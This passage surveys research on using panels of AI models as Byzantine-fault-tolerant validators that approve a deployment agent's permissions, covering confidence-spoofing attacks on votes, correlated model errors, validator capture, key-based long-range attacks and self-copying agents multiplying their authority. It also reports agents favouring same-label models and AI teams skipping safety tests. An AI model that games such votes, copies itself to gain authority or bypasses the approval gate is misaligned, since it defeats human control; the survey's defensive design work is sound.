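*A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (Flagg and Hernandez-Vargas, 2026) tests more recent models. Five agents play specialists, such as a security reviewer and a cost optimiser, who must agree on the design of a medical tracking app. Each agent describes its preferred design with six numbers between 0 and 1, and ordinary code measures how far apart the designs are.

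The paper reports nine runs, one for each combination of three models and three communication patterns. Eight reached the target level of agreement, in 9 to 18 rounds. The ninth, with Claude Opus 4.8, used up its token budget just short of the target. With GPT-5.4-Mini, agents took 12 rounds when they heard from everyone in every round, and 9 when the code switched to messages between neighbours once the group was close to agreement.

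No run included an adversary, and the agents had instructions to bring their positions closer together in every round. In tests without that instruction, disagreement often grew. Such an instruction would make a vote on permissions unreliable, because it would have pushed validator 5 to drop its sound objection about customer records.

Models that campaign for votes can also respond to factors unrelated to the proposal. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) includes transcripts of agents electing a leader, in which one agent appeals to another as "a fellow Gpt agent" and moves its support to a candidate with the same label. The labels were not always accurate, since the experimenters told at least one Qwen agent that it was a Gemma model. An operator can withhold which model made a proposal and how other models voted, since a validator does not need this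 information.

### Voting schemes designed for models

The classical protocols give every validator an equal vote, although some models are much better than others at a given task. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving more weight to confident agents. Each agent answers a question and states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1. It then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. In another version, a small classifier uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is right.

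The scheme seems robust. With seven agents, six of them "Byzantine", the version that uses the agents' internal activity gave the right group answer on all ten maths questions and all ten safety questions. The version that uses the agents' stated confidence was right on 90% to 100% of the maths questions but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions, depending on which agents could communicate. In a preliminary test, groups of seven conventional agents with fixed answers failed when more than two or three were faulty.

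The "Byzantine" agents were only weaker models trying to answer correctly, such as GPT-3.5-turbo alongside GPT-4o-mini. In one maths test where agents stated their confidence, 70% of their first answers were right, so the six "Byzantine" agents must have been right at least 65% of the time. Zheng and colleagues also chose the ten questions in each set because strong models tend to get them right and weak ones tend to get them wrong, which favours a method designed to identify the stronger model.

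A real attacker would claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this with agents that gave poor answers with a stated confidence of 1.0. One such attacker among seven agents did serious damage. On a set of maths problems, the majority of the honest agents ended up right only 38% to 49% of the time.

The proposed alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what agents claim about themselves. Each agent scores the answers it receives, discards up to a set number that score worse than its own, and uses the rest to revise its answer. On the same problems, the honest majority was right 78% to 79% of the time.

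Lee and colleagues also ran both schemes with GPT-5.6-sol, using four honest agents and three attackers on problems from a difficult mathematics competition. With weighting by stated confidence, the honest majority was right on 10% of the problems, compared with 93.3% with Self-Anchored Consensus. All four honest agents had solved every problem before they exchanged any messages, so a plain majority vote on their first answers, without discussion, would have been right every time and outperformed both schemes.

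Discussion was more useful when the honest agents differed in ability. In a test with smaller models, Self-Anchored Consensus raised the weaker agents' accuracy from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, and the stronger agents also improved slightly.

DecentLLMs, a system described by Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, separates answering from judging. Several worker agents answer a question at the same time, and evaluator agents score each answer on five criteria. The system combines the evaluators' scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

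*s* = arg min over *z* of Σ ‖*z* − *A*ₖ‖

where *A*ₖ is the list of five scores from evaluator *k*. With only one criterion, this is the ordinary median. Suppose five honest evaluators give a good answer 78, 80, 82, 84 and 85 points, and two attackers give it zero. The average falls to about 58, but the median is still 80.

DecentLLMs correctly answered 71 of 100 questions from a hard multiple-choice test. Jo and Park estimate that a system in which two-thirds of the agents must accept a leader's answer would get 64 right, and one that needs a simple majority would get 50. They did not run those systems, but assumed that the leader would propose a middling answer just good enough to pass, which favours their own design.

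The researchers tested resistance to attack on a single question. Eight honest evaluators faced a growing number of attackers, who gave full marks to a bad answer and zero to all the others. The system chose a correct answer with up to six attackers but chose the bad one with seven, even though honest evaluators were still the majority. The bad answer contained obvious advertising, so this was an easy test. The researchers warn that the method becomes easier to manipulate when honest evaluators disagree widely.

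| Scheme | Faulty agents | What the faulty agents did | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence read from internal activity (Zheng and colleagues) | 6 of 7 | Answered honestly with a weaker model | 100% correct | One agent in seven correct at the start |
| Stated confidence (Lee and colleagues) | 3 of 7 | Gave poor answers and claimed certainty | 10% correct | Every honest agent correct at the start |
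| Self-Anchored Consensus (Lee and colleagues) | 3 of 7 | The same | 93.3% correct | The same |
| Geometric median (Jo and Park) | 6 of 14 evaluators | Gave false scores | Correct on the one question tested | Wrong with 7 of 15 |

### Why more than a third can be faulty in these tests

The results in the table are consistent with the classical bound, even though more than a third of the agents were faulty in each case. Beyond that bound, no protocol for a partially synchronous network can withstand every possible attack, but it can still withstand some. An experiment in which one kind of attack fails does not show that the others would fail too. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, the weaker models made no deliberate attack.

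These tests also differ from the task PBFT is designed for. PBFT has to keep validators in agreement while a traitor tells different peers different things, which none of the attackers in these tests did. If everyone sees the same list of answers, nobody can split the group this way, and a simple majority is enough to settle the count. A maths problem also has a right answer that a capable model can often recognise, so one agent with a sound solution can convince six mistaken ones.

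DecentLLMs has a further advantage because it assumes a synchronous network and uses signatures. Under these conditions, the classical bound of 2*f* + 1 validators already allows nearly half of them to be faulty.

None of these schemes could protect the seven-validator example if six validators were malicious, because any five of those six could form a certificate by themselves, regardless of how confident any validator is.

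### Do different models make different mistakes?

Long before language models, engineers hoped diversity would make voting reliable. Several teams would write separate programs to the same specification, and the programs would vote on each result. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program, and the researchers ran them on a million test cases. Most of the programs were very reliable, but several failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would explain. Castro and Liskov's advice to use independently written software is still sensible, but nobody should assume that such programs fail independently.

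Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. On another set, with more options per question, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

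Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for which company made them. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. An operator who chooses the seven best models from seven companies may therefore get less diversity than expected.

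The same study found that a model acting as a judge overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from its own company. If the deployment agent runs on the same model as several validators, the validators may be convinced by the same faulty reasoning that convinced the agent.

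*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how such overlaps affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The panel was right on 72% of the items. If the models had made mistakes independently at the same individual rates, the panel would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight barely improved accuracy.

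All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their mistakes had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. A unanimous vote by AI validators is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although some of these items were ambiguous and human annotators often disagreed on them.

The paper's estimate of how many independent votes a panel is worth uses a standard formula from survey statistics:

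effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

where *k* is the number of voters and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. On the sentence task, *φ* was 0.391. Seven validators with that correlation would be worth about 2.1 independent votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth less than 2.6. Giving more weight to the better models or using a standard statistical method to combine the votes closed at most 11% of the gap in accuracy.

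The overlap also appears when models estimate probabilities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made no real difference.

An attacker can exploit these similarities. According to *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), planted instructions that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average.

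Using different models can still help. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) studied agents running on small models, each of which evaluated policy options from an assigned point of view, such as a particular set of values. When all the agents used the same model, they tended to choose the same option regardless of point of view. Using a different model for each point of view reduced this false consensus considerably. However, the study measured disagreement among the agents, and a group can disagree more without making fewer mistakes.

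Most of these measurements cover models from 2025 or earlier, and they concern exam questions, sentences and forecasts, so an operator cannot use them to set a voting threshold for permission requests.

### When each agent leaves the checking to others

Even a model that can spot a problem may not look for one if it shares the job with others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine that all ran the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

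In each team, a manager divided the work among eight coders. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for programs written by one agent. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A model's behaviour on its own, or in a team on one task, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a team on another task.

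The transcripts point to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents, noticed harm less often, and less often tried to fix the harm they noticed. Across the five models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points. The evidence was weaker for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

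Several remedies, including a group chat and peer review, were unreliable. Even telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the gap on the sepsis task. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document of safety requirements, and one coder had the duty to test the whole system and the authority to change any part of it.

These teams were building software rather than voting, and all of them used Claude models, so the findings apply to validators only by analogy. But a validator that knows six others will examine the same request has a similar reason to skip a tedious test. General reminders had little effect, so it may work better to assign specific checks, such as trying the deployment agent's new permission on a copy of the production system. Since two validators may be Byzantine, at least three should carry out each important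 check, and all seven should see the results.

### Let code run the vote and models judge the request

The experiments support using ordinary code to run the protocol, because models that manage their own agreement can stall on a task that a short program solves every time. The models should only judge the proposal, and each should do so independently.

For the deployment agent's request, code would send each validator the same proposal, the written safety requirements and the evidence assigned to that validator. The model would return "approve" or "reject" with its reasons, without seeing the other votes. Code would then check the reply's format, attach the proposal's hash, sign the vote and exchange the protocol messages. If a model did not answer in time, code would record an abstention. No model would decide which validator leads, whether enough validators have approved, or when to stop.

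Isolating the validators from one another prevents a confident attacker from persuading the others, and it stops appeals to a shared model family. It does not make the validators' errors independent, because seven models can make the same mistake without communicating.

Isolation also prevents validators from learning from each other's objections. In the original vote, only one validator noticed that the access would reach customer records, and the five that approved never saw its objection. The operator could partly fix this by adding a second stage. After all the votes are in, code would circulate the written objections without names, and each validator could withdraw its approval but not add a new one. Persuasive text could then block a change but not get one approved. Two Byzantine validators might still use false objections to block good changes. None of the experiments above tested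 this second stage.

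## Changing the voters, the voting rules and the agents' authority

If the seven validators wrongly give the deployment agent write access, they can vote to withdraw it the next day. A mistake about who votes is harder to correct, because a validator that should never have joined votes on its own removal. A bad voting rule can also be hard to reverse. If the group raises its threshold from five approvals to seven, any single validator can block a return to five.

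Changing the set of validators or their voting rules is called reconfiguration. It can go wrong technically, when old and new validators make decisions at the same time, or politically, when one party slowly gathers enough votes to control the group.

### Why two sets of validators must not act at once

Two quorums of five validators are guaranteed to share at least three members only if both come from the same group of seven. Suppose the group replaces validators 4, 5 and 6 with validators 7, 8 and 9, and the news spreads slowly. Validators 0, 1, 4, 5 and 6 still use the old list and approve thirty days of write access. Validators 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 use the new list and approve permanent access at the same position in the history. Both certificates have five valid signatures, and no validator has signed twice or broken a rule.

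The danger remains even when only one validator is replaced. If validator 7 replaces validator 6, the old and new lists together contain eight validators, so a quorum from each may share only two members, and both may be Byzantine. The old set must therefore stop at a point that everyone can identify, before the new set starts.

### A handover, step by step

*It's not a lie if you don't get caught* (Clement, Crooks and colleagues, 2026) describes Gauss, a system that manages such handovers for the Rialo blockchain. Gauss can change the members, the number of faults tolerated and even the agreement protocol, because it requires only that each protocol produce one agreed list of decisions. A handover in the example ecosystem would work as follows.

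1. The old validators approve a proposal that lists the new members, their public keys, the new threshold and the number of the next epoch. An epoch is the period during which one set of validators and one set of voting rules are in force.
2. Each new member copies the current state, including the agents' permissions and the record of past decisions. It then sends a signed "ready" message, which the old validators add to their list of decisions. The old validators keep deciding ordinary requests in the meantime.
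3. The last ready message closes the old epoch. If it is entry 57, every correct validator can see from the shared list that the epoch ended there.
4. Each old validator signs a handover certificate and sends it to the new set. The certificate names both epochs and the closing entry, and it includes the hash of the previous handover certificate, so the handovers form a chain.
5. The new set takes over once its own list contains *f* + 1 of these signed messages. With two Byzantine validators in the old set, that means three messages, at least one of which comes from a correct validator. The old validators can then shut down.

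Some protocols work on several decisions at once, so the old validators may still finish entries 58 and 59 after the epoch has closed. Gauss allows this but ignores the results, and the agents concerned must resubmit their requests. The "lie" in the paper's title is that the old protocol reports these decisions as final even though they never reach the rest of the system.

Gauss waits for every new member to report ready, so one faulty member could delay the handover indefinitely. The old validators can prevent this by approving a different proposal, which cancels the pending one. In tests on a local network with groups of 4 to 13 validators, waiting for the ready messages took about 93% of the handover time.

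In the example, each vote would have to include the epoch number as well as the hash of the proposal and the structure counter. Unlike the counter, the epoch number goes up only when the voters or their rules change. Suppose an epoch with a threshold of five ends when four validators have approved a request, and the new rules require only four approvals. The four signatures still do not form a certificate, because they belong to the old epoch, which required five.

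### Making old keys useless

Validators that leave the group may keep their private keys. If an execution gate was offline during the handover and still has the old validator list, five former validators can give it a certificate that looks valid. Petr Kuznetsov and Andrei Tonkikh discuss this "I still work here" attack in *Asynchronous Reconfiguration with Byzantine Failures* (2020).

Old keys also allow an attacker to rewrite history. A newcomer normally starts from the first set of validators and checks each handover in turn. *On the Limits of Consensus under Dynamic Availability and Reconfiguration* (Neu, Nieto and Ren, 2025) explains that an attacker who collects enough old keys can sign a different series of handovers, ending with validators of the attacker's choice. This is called a long-range attack. The false history passes every check, and the attack can happen years after the real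 validators left.

Destroying the keys prevents both attacks. In a forward-secure signature scheme, the public key stays the same, but the owner regularly computes a new private key from the old one, then deletes the old one. Nobody can feasibly reverse the calculation, so someone who steals today's key cannot sign for an earlier period. Kuznetsov and Tonkikh tie these periods to membership changes and ask at least a quorum of the outgoing validators to destroy their keys before the new set takes over. In the example, five validators would report destroying their keys. Two of them might be lying, but the other three keys would be gone, leaving at most four keys when a certificate needs five signatures.

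An operator that backs up a validator's whole machine may accidentally keep an old key. Keeping the key in a signing chip avoids this, if the chip supports the kind of signature the validator uses.

Blockchains that use deposits have a partial defence against long-range attacks, because they can hold a validator's deposit for several weeks after the validator leaves and confiscate it if the validator misuses its key. According to *BMS* (2021), permissioned systems that manage their own membership typically have no protection against these attacks. The example ecosystem is permissioned, so it would need to require key destruction explicitly.

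Another defence is to give newcomers a recent list of validators from a source they trust. Neu and colleagues object that this is circular, because a system for reaching agreement then depends on another system to agree on the list. The objection is strong for an open blockchain but matters less for a few organisations that already trust a common registry to record which keys belong to whom.

### The fault limit moves when members come and go

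A safe handover ensures that only one set of validators is in charge, but the new set may contain too many Byzantine members. *Foundations of Dynamic BFT* (Duan and Zhang, 2022) gave the first formal treatment of Byzantine fault tolerance with members that join and leave. *Hydra* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such a group can exceed its limit. A group of ten validators tolerates three Byzantine members. If it has three and one correct validator leaves, the remaining nine still include three Byzantine members but tolerate only two. If a fourth Byzantine validator joins instead, the group of eleven still tolerates only three.

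Duan and Zhang's protocol, Dyno, assumes that this never happens and that the correct members always form a quorum. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic when any member may ask to leave. Their protocol, Hydra, allows the limit to be exceeded for a while. It relies on a small core of correct validators that never leave and take turns as leader. If the group stalls, the leader identifies members whose behaviour has been inconsistent and starts removing them.

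The core can be small, since with three Byzantine validators Hydra needs at least two permanent correct ones. But someone has to choose them at the start, and they must stay correct for as long as the system runs. This is hard to ensure with AI validators, because their models and prompts change. The removal procedure also does not help against members that behave consistently while approving harmful changes.

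Liu and colleagues also point out that Byzantine members may behave correctly even after their number exceeds the limit. The group then continues to work normally, and more Byzantine members can join before anyone notices a problem.

### How two votes out of seven can become control

Suppose one party secretly controls two of the seven validators through companies that appear unrelated. It nominates three more validators, one at a time. Each has a genuine key, passes the registry's identity checks and has a good record, so enough of the other validators approve them. For each group size, the table uses the lowest threshold that prevents conflicting decisions.

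| Validators | Party's votes | Byzantine validators tolerated | Approvals needed | Outside approvals the party needs | Can the party block every change? | Can it help form conflicting certificates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | No | No |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 | Yes | No |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 2 | Yes | Yes |

The party can block every change as soon as its first newcomer joins, because the other five validators can no longer reach the threshold of six. When the group has ten members, the party holds five votes and a certificate needs seven. It cannot approve anything alone, but if two correct validators vote for one version of a change and two others vote for a conflicting version, the party can add its five votes to each and get both certified.

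The steps also get easier. The party needed three outside approvals to admit each of its first two newcomers, but only two to admit the third. Five more admissions would give it 10 of 15 votes, enough to approve any change by itself. Expelling correct validators instead would be quicker, because after three expulsions the party would hold five of seven votes and the threshold would be back at five.

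All of this can happen if the correct validators misjudge a series of applications that each look reasonable, even with no forged signature and no flaw in the protocol.

### Limits on turnover

Large blockchains limit how fast their validators can change. On Ethereum, validators deposit the currency ether (ETH), and their votes count in proportion to the amount. According to *EIP-8061* (D'Amato and Elowsson, 2025), a draft proposal to relax the limits, the network lets at most 256 ETH join and 256 ETH leave by the ordinary route every 6.4 minutes, or about 0.16% of all deposited ETH per day in each direction. The limit on leaving exists to prevent double finality, in which two conflicting histories both become final.

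The limits on validator turnover determine how long a computer can be offline and still recognise the right validators when it returns. By the designers' measure, turnover takes about 15.7 days to reduce the network's safety by 10%. An exit reduces safety twice as much as a new deposit of the same size.

Slow turnover has drawbacks too. After a large group of validators left in 2025, the exit queue grew to more than forty days. D'Amato and Elowsson note that long queues can also slow recovery, because the network may need many validators to leave before it can finalise decisions again. Their proposal would allow faster exits and reduce the 15.7 days to about 7.

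These percentages do not suit a small group, where replacing one of seven validators changes 14% of the votes at once. A rule such as "one new validator a month" would not prevent capture. The party in the example added validators one at a time, so the rule would only have made the process take three months.

A better rule limits the total number of exits over a longer period. Another proposal on Ethereum's standards site would do this by replacing the fixed limit on each short period with a maximum of 50,400 exits in any two weeks, about 5% of the validators. An operator with 3% of the validators could then leave immediately, but only if few others had left recently.

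In the example ecosystem, no operator should hold more than one vote after any change, counting subsidiaries and other known affiliates as one operator. Hidden owners can still get around this rule.

A second limit can cover hidden ownership by treating every recent newcomer as potentially hostile. Suppose the group starts with *n*₀ validators, of which at most *b* are Byzantine, and admits *a* newcomers without removing anyone. In the worst case it then has *b* + *a* Byzantine validators, and this total must not exceed what the larger group tolerates:

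*b* + *a* ≤ (*n*₀ + *a* − 1) / 3

which simplifies to

*a* ≤ (*n*₀ − 1 − 3*b*) / 2

If two of the seven original validators may be Byzantine, the group cannot safely admit anyone on this assumption. If only one may be Byzantine, it can admit one newcomer. A group of ten validators with one Byzantine member could admit three. Once the group reaches its limit, somebody has to investigate who controls the newcomers before it admits any more.

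This strict rule might be impractical for a growing ecosystem, but it shows that a group of seven that already expects two Byzantine members has no margin for error when admitting new members.

### Removing validators that can block their own removal

Any three of the seven validators can prevent their own removal by refusing to sign, and so can any four of ten. The party with five of ten votes can therefore block any ordinary vote to remove it, even if the other five validators discover what it has done.

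Excluding three accused validators from the vote leaves four, which is still too few if the threshold stays at five. If the threshold falls to three out of those four, two Byzantine validators and one that they mislead could accuse three correct validators and expel them.

Fixed terms do not solve the problem either. If each validator's membership ended after six months unless five validators renewed it, a hostile group of three could not renew its own memberships without help. But it could block everyone else's renewal, and the ecosystem would stop working.

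Removing a validator that signs two conflicting votes doesn't require a vote, because the signed votes prove the violation and ordinary code can suspend the validator's key. There is no such proof when a validator fails to vote or approves a harmful change.

The remaining cases need an authority outside the vote. Kuznetsov and Tonkikh allow a quorum of administrators, chosen in advance, to act in place of the validators and sign a membership change. In the example, the administrators could be people from the organisations that own the production system. Their keys should let them remove a validator or suspend voting but not grant permissions, so that someone who steals the keys cannot use them to bypass the vote.

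### What happens to permissions when an agent changes

Operators will replace, copy and restore the deployment agent much more often than they change the validators. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that approving each new version separately can multiply an agent's authority. In the paper's example, an agent that may spend at most 100 units produces two modified copies. Each copy passes a check that it stays within the original limit, but if both receive the original's permissions, they can spend 200 units between them.

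Copies of an agent can also become dangerous in combination. If one keeps permission to read sensitive data and the other keeps permission to send data outside the company, together they could leak the data. Copying a validator must also not turn one vote into two.

Zhu and Wang treat each version as a separate "generation", with its own number, one parent and a recorded share of the parent's authority. A ledger outside the agents' control stores these records, and a component called a broker consults it before every protected action. Different rules apply to each kind of change:

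- **Replacement.** One indivisible step deactivates the old version and activates the new one. If the computer crashes in the middle, exactly one of them is active afterwards.
- **Copying.** The original becomes inactive, and the copies divide what remains of its authority. In the prototype, only one copy can receive any particular permission.
- **Revocation.** Cancelling a version's authority also cancels that of every version descended from it. A copy that was offline at the time finds out when it next attempts a protected action.
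- **Rollback.** An operator can restore old software, but the restored version gets a new number and needs new approval. It does not recover money that later versions have spent.

For budgets, the central condition is

spent by all versions + unspent budgets of all active versions ≤ original grant

For example, if an agent has spent 90 of its 100 units when a new version replaces it, the new version can spend only the remaining 10. Under these rules, two copies of the deployment agent could not both have write access to the production system. Restoring last month's version should not restart the thirty days either, although the prototype tracks budgets rather than expiry dates.

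A version that needs authority that does not come from its parent must get a new grant from an independent source, and it can do so only when no other version is active. No version can approve itself. The approver and the proposer must also be under different control, so a second account with the same owner does not qualify.

Zhu and Wang prove six theorems, which show that authority cannot grow through replacement, copying or rollback, that revocation reaches every descendant, and that no agent can approve its own successor. The proofs rest on ten assumptions. The most demanding is that every protected action goes through the broker, since an agent with another route to the production system could ignore the ledger. The theorems do not show that a new version's code is safe or that its approver judged it well.

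The system should allow 14 of the 32 test cases and reject the other 18. Zhu and Wang compared their rules with four simpler ones.

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Accept any agent whose session is still open | 14 |
| Reject any agent whose software has changed | 18 |
| Cancel authority along recorded delegation links | 23 |
| Check each new version separately against a fixed limit | 29 |
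| The full set of rules | 32 |

Zhu and Wang wrote the system, the cases and the expected answers, so the perfect score mainly shows that the prototype does what they intended. The separate check on each version missed only the copied budget and two violations inherited from earlier versions. The prototype also survived 16 deliberately timed crashes, with exactly one version active after each.

They then connected the prototype to two public systems for self-modifying agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. The change tested with the Darwin Gödel Machine was a single edit that the researchers, not an agent, had written. The prototype does not check real digital signatures, and a single program maintains its ledger by writing to files. A group of validators could maintain the ledger instead, because Byzantine agreement would give them the single order of changes that the ledger needs,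 but the tests did not cover this.

### One experiment in revising a voting rule

In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), two researchers at the Spanish bank Santander, let language models revise their own decision rule. Six evaluators, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, judged six designs for Byzantine agreement protocols. Each evaluator had a speciality, such as proofs, simplicity or cost. All six designs had already passed a check for four fixed requirements, including tolerating faults in just under a third of participants and having an explanation of at most 500 words.

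The researchers applied four decision rules to the same designs.

| Decision rule | Designs accepted out of six |
|---|---|
| Any evaluator can veto | 0 |
| Average score of at least 0.6 | 6 |
| Rule designed by the evaluators | 2 |
| The same rule after one revision | 3 |

The evaluators designed their rule after seeing that the veto blocked everything. The rule rejects a design if another scores at least as well with every evaluator and better with at least one, or if any evaluator considers it much worse than the best alternative. Each remaining design needs enough support within a limited number of rounds, and every concrete technical objection to it must be answered. These conditions prevent a good average score from outweighing a serious flaw.

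The evaluators proposed new numerical settings for the rule, such as how much worse than the best alternative a design may be. A revision needed approval from four of the six evaluators and had to pass an outside check that certain properties, or invariants, still held. For example, the rule still had to finish in a limited time, record the reasons for its decisions and reject any design that failed the fixed requirements. Five evaluators approved the revision, and the researchers kept the old version so they could restore it.

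The experiment provides very little evidence about whether such revisions are safe. It ran once, with one revision and no attackers, and another run of the same models might have produced different scores. The researchers had no independent measure of which designs deserved acceptance, so the rise from two to three might be an improvement or a mistake. They present the study only as a demonstration that such a revision is technically possible.

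None of the stated invariants sets a minimum level of strictness. In the experiment, the evaluators were told to design a rule that accepted more than the veto did, and the revision accepted even more. A series of similar revisions could make the rule steadily more lenient while passing every check. For the deployment agent, a useful invariant would compare each new rule with the original as well as with the previous version.

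### Which rules the validators should not be able to change

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz suggest building a real system on a base layer of legal, regulatory and risk limits that the agents cannot modify. Above it, the agents could adjust the decision rule within set bounds, and people would approve significant changes. In an ecosystem that votes on its own structure, the base layer should also include the rules that make the vote meaningful.

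If approval requires only four of seven validators, a single Byzantine validator could help approve two conflicting changes. The execution gate should therefore calculate the lowest permissible threshold from the number of validators and reject any voting rule that sets a lower one. The group could still choose a higher threshold.

The limit of one vote per operator also belongs in the base layer, because a party that is gaining votes would otherwise try to abolish it first. The base layer should include the rule that copies divide their parent's authority, the ban on approving one's own successor, and the outside authority's power to remove validators. Validators who would benefit from weakening any of these rules may be among those voting on it.

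Other rules can remain open to change, including how long validators have to answer, which evidence each one examines and how long temporary permissions last. A bad choice about these rules can do harm, but the group can still reverse the choice.

Fixed rules can contain errors, like the firewall rule that accepted every address on the internet, so somebody must be able to correct them. The organisations that own the ecosystem are the natural choice, using a slower procedure that does not depend on the validators' votes. The list of fixed rules must itself be fixed. Otherwise five validators could vote to remove the threshold from the list and then vote to lower it to four.

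## Complete designs, from the vote to the enforced change

The validators' vote and any rule they cannot change constrain the deployment agent only if it cannot reach the production system without asking them and nothing else can grant it permission. In the running example, this depends on the execution gate.

### What an approval has to identify

A certificate should lock in more than the wording of a request. In Semantic Quorum Assurance, He and Yu's voting system, a proposal is an "execution contract" that lists the target, the operation and conditions that must still hold afterwards. For example, a contract to delete backup files older than 30 days might require at least one backup volume to remain and the database to be online. The proposing agent also submits an evidence chain, a signed record of the measurements it read, the tools it used and the reasons it gave.

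Each validator's signed vote includes the hash of this evidence, the validator's role, its reasons and a confidence score. Suppose five validators approve the deployment agent's access because a report lists no connection to the customer database. If someone later substitutes a report that does list one, its hash will not match the one in the votes. An investigator can therefore confirm which report the validators relied on, though the hash does not show whether that report was accurate.

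The gate in this design also checks that the right validators voted. A fixed calculation selects a panel for each contract from the validator registry, and the gate repeats the calculation. A dishonest vote-collecting program therefore cannot ask twenty validators and submit only the favourable answers. However, the calculation uses the contract's hash to break ties between equally ranked validators, so a proposer that knows the registry could try small changes to the contract's wording until it gets a friendlier panel. The example ecosystem avoids this problem because all seven validators vote on everything.

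An unused approval certificate should also expire, perhaps after an hour. Otherwise, in an ecosystem where the counter rarely advances, the agent could keep an approval for months and use it when circumstances have changed. The thirty days of write access are counted separately, starting when the gate grants access.

He and Yu (2026), in *OpenKedge*, deal with what happens after approval. They reduce each approved request to an action *a*, a resource *r* and a time limit *t*:

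*C* = (*a*, *r*, *t*)

On Amazon's cloud service, He and Yu's system then creates a temporary credential that covers only this action on this resource. If an attacker tricks the agent into targeting another server, the credential does not work there. They assume that such tricks will succeed and try to limit the damage. The credential gives no protection inside the approved resource, so an agent with write access to production can still write harmful code to it.

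### When the system changes after the vote

Because the gate rejects certificates with an old counter value, any other change that takes effect after the vote forces the agent to ask for approval again. This is safe, but in a busy ecosystem requests could fail repeatedly. To avoid this, He and Yu keep separate counters for separate parts of the system, such as individual database clusters, so that a change to one part does not invalidate certificates for another.

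Separate counters can miss a dangerous combination of changes. One vote might give the agent write access to production while another, under the network's counter, connects production to the customer database. Each certificate is current, but together the changes expose customer records. A proposal should therefore list every part of the system its safety depends on, and the gate should check the counter for each part.

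A counter also records only the changes that pass through the gate. It stays the same when traffic rises, a disk fails or an engineer edits a setting by hand. This is another reason for the gate to recheck a proposal's conditions just before it acts, but He and Yu describe this check inconsistently. In one passage the gate checks that the conditions hold, and in another it checks only that they are "structurally sound". A gate that checked only structure would accept a correctly written condition that is false.

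Even a live test leaves a short gap before the change takes effect. Some systems can close it. Kubernetes, software for running programs across many servers, can for example reject an update that was prepared for an older version of a resource.

### Splitting the power to act

Anyone who takes over a single gate can ignore every vote. A threshold signature avoids this by dividing the power to act among the validators. The production system accepts only commands signed with one private key, and no machine ever holds the whole key. Each validator holds a share of it, and any five shares can produce a signature.

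The usual method hides the key *s* in a random polynomial of degree four, with all arithmetic done modulo a large prime number:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴

The validators are numbered from 1, and validator *i* holds the value *f*(*i*). Five points determine the curve and therefore *s*, which is *f*(0). Four points fit every possible value of *s* equally well, so four colluding validators learn nothing about the key. To approve a command, each validator computes a partial signature from its share. Anyone can combine five of these into an ordinary signature without reconstructing *s*. The validators can also create their shares jointly, so that nobody knows the key even at the start.

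If three of the seven validators lose their shares, the remaining four cannot sign anything. Any five validators can also sign without following the rest of the procedure, because the signature does not show that they looked at the evidence or checked the counter. Each validator's signing software should therefore run the gate's checks before it uses its share.

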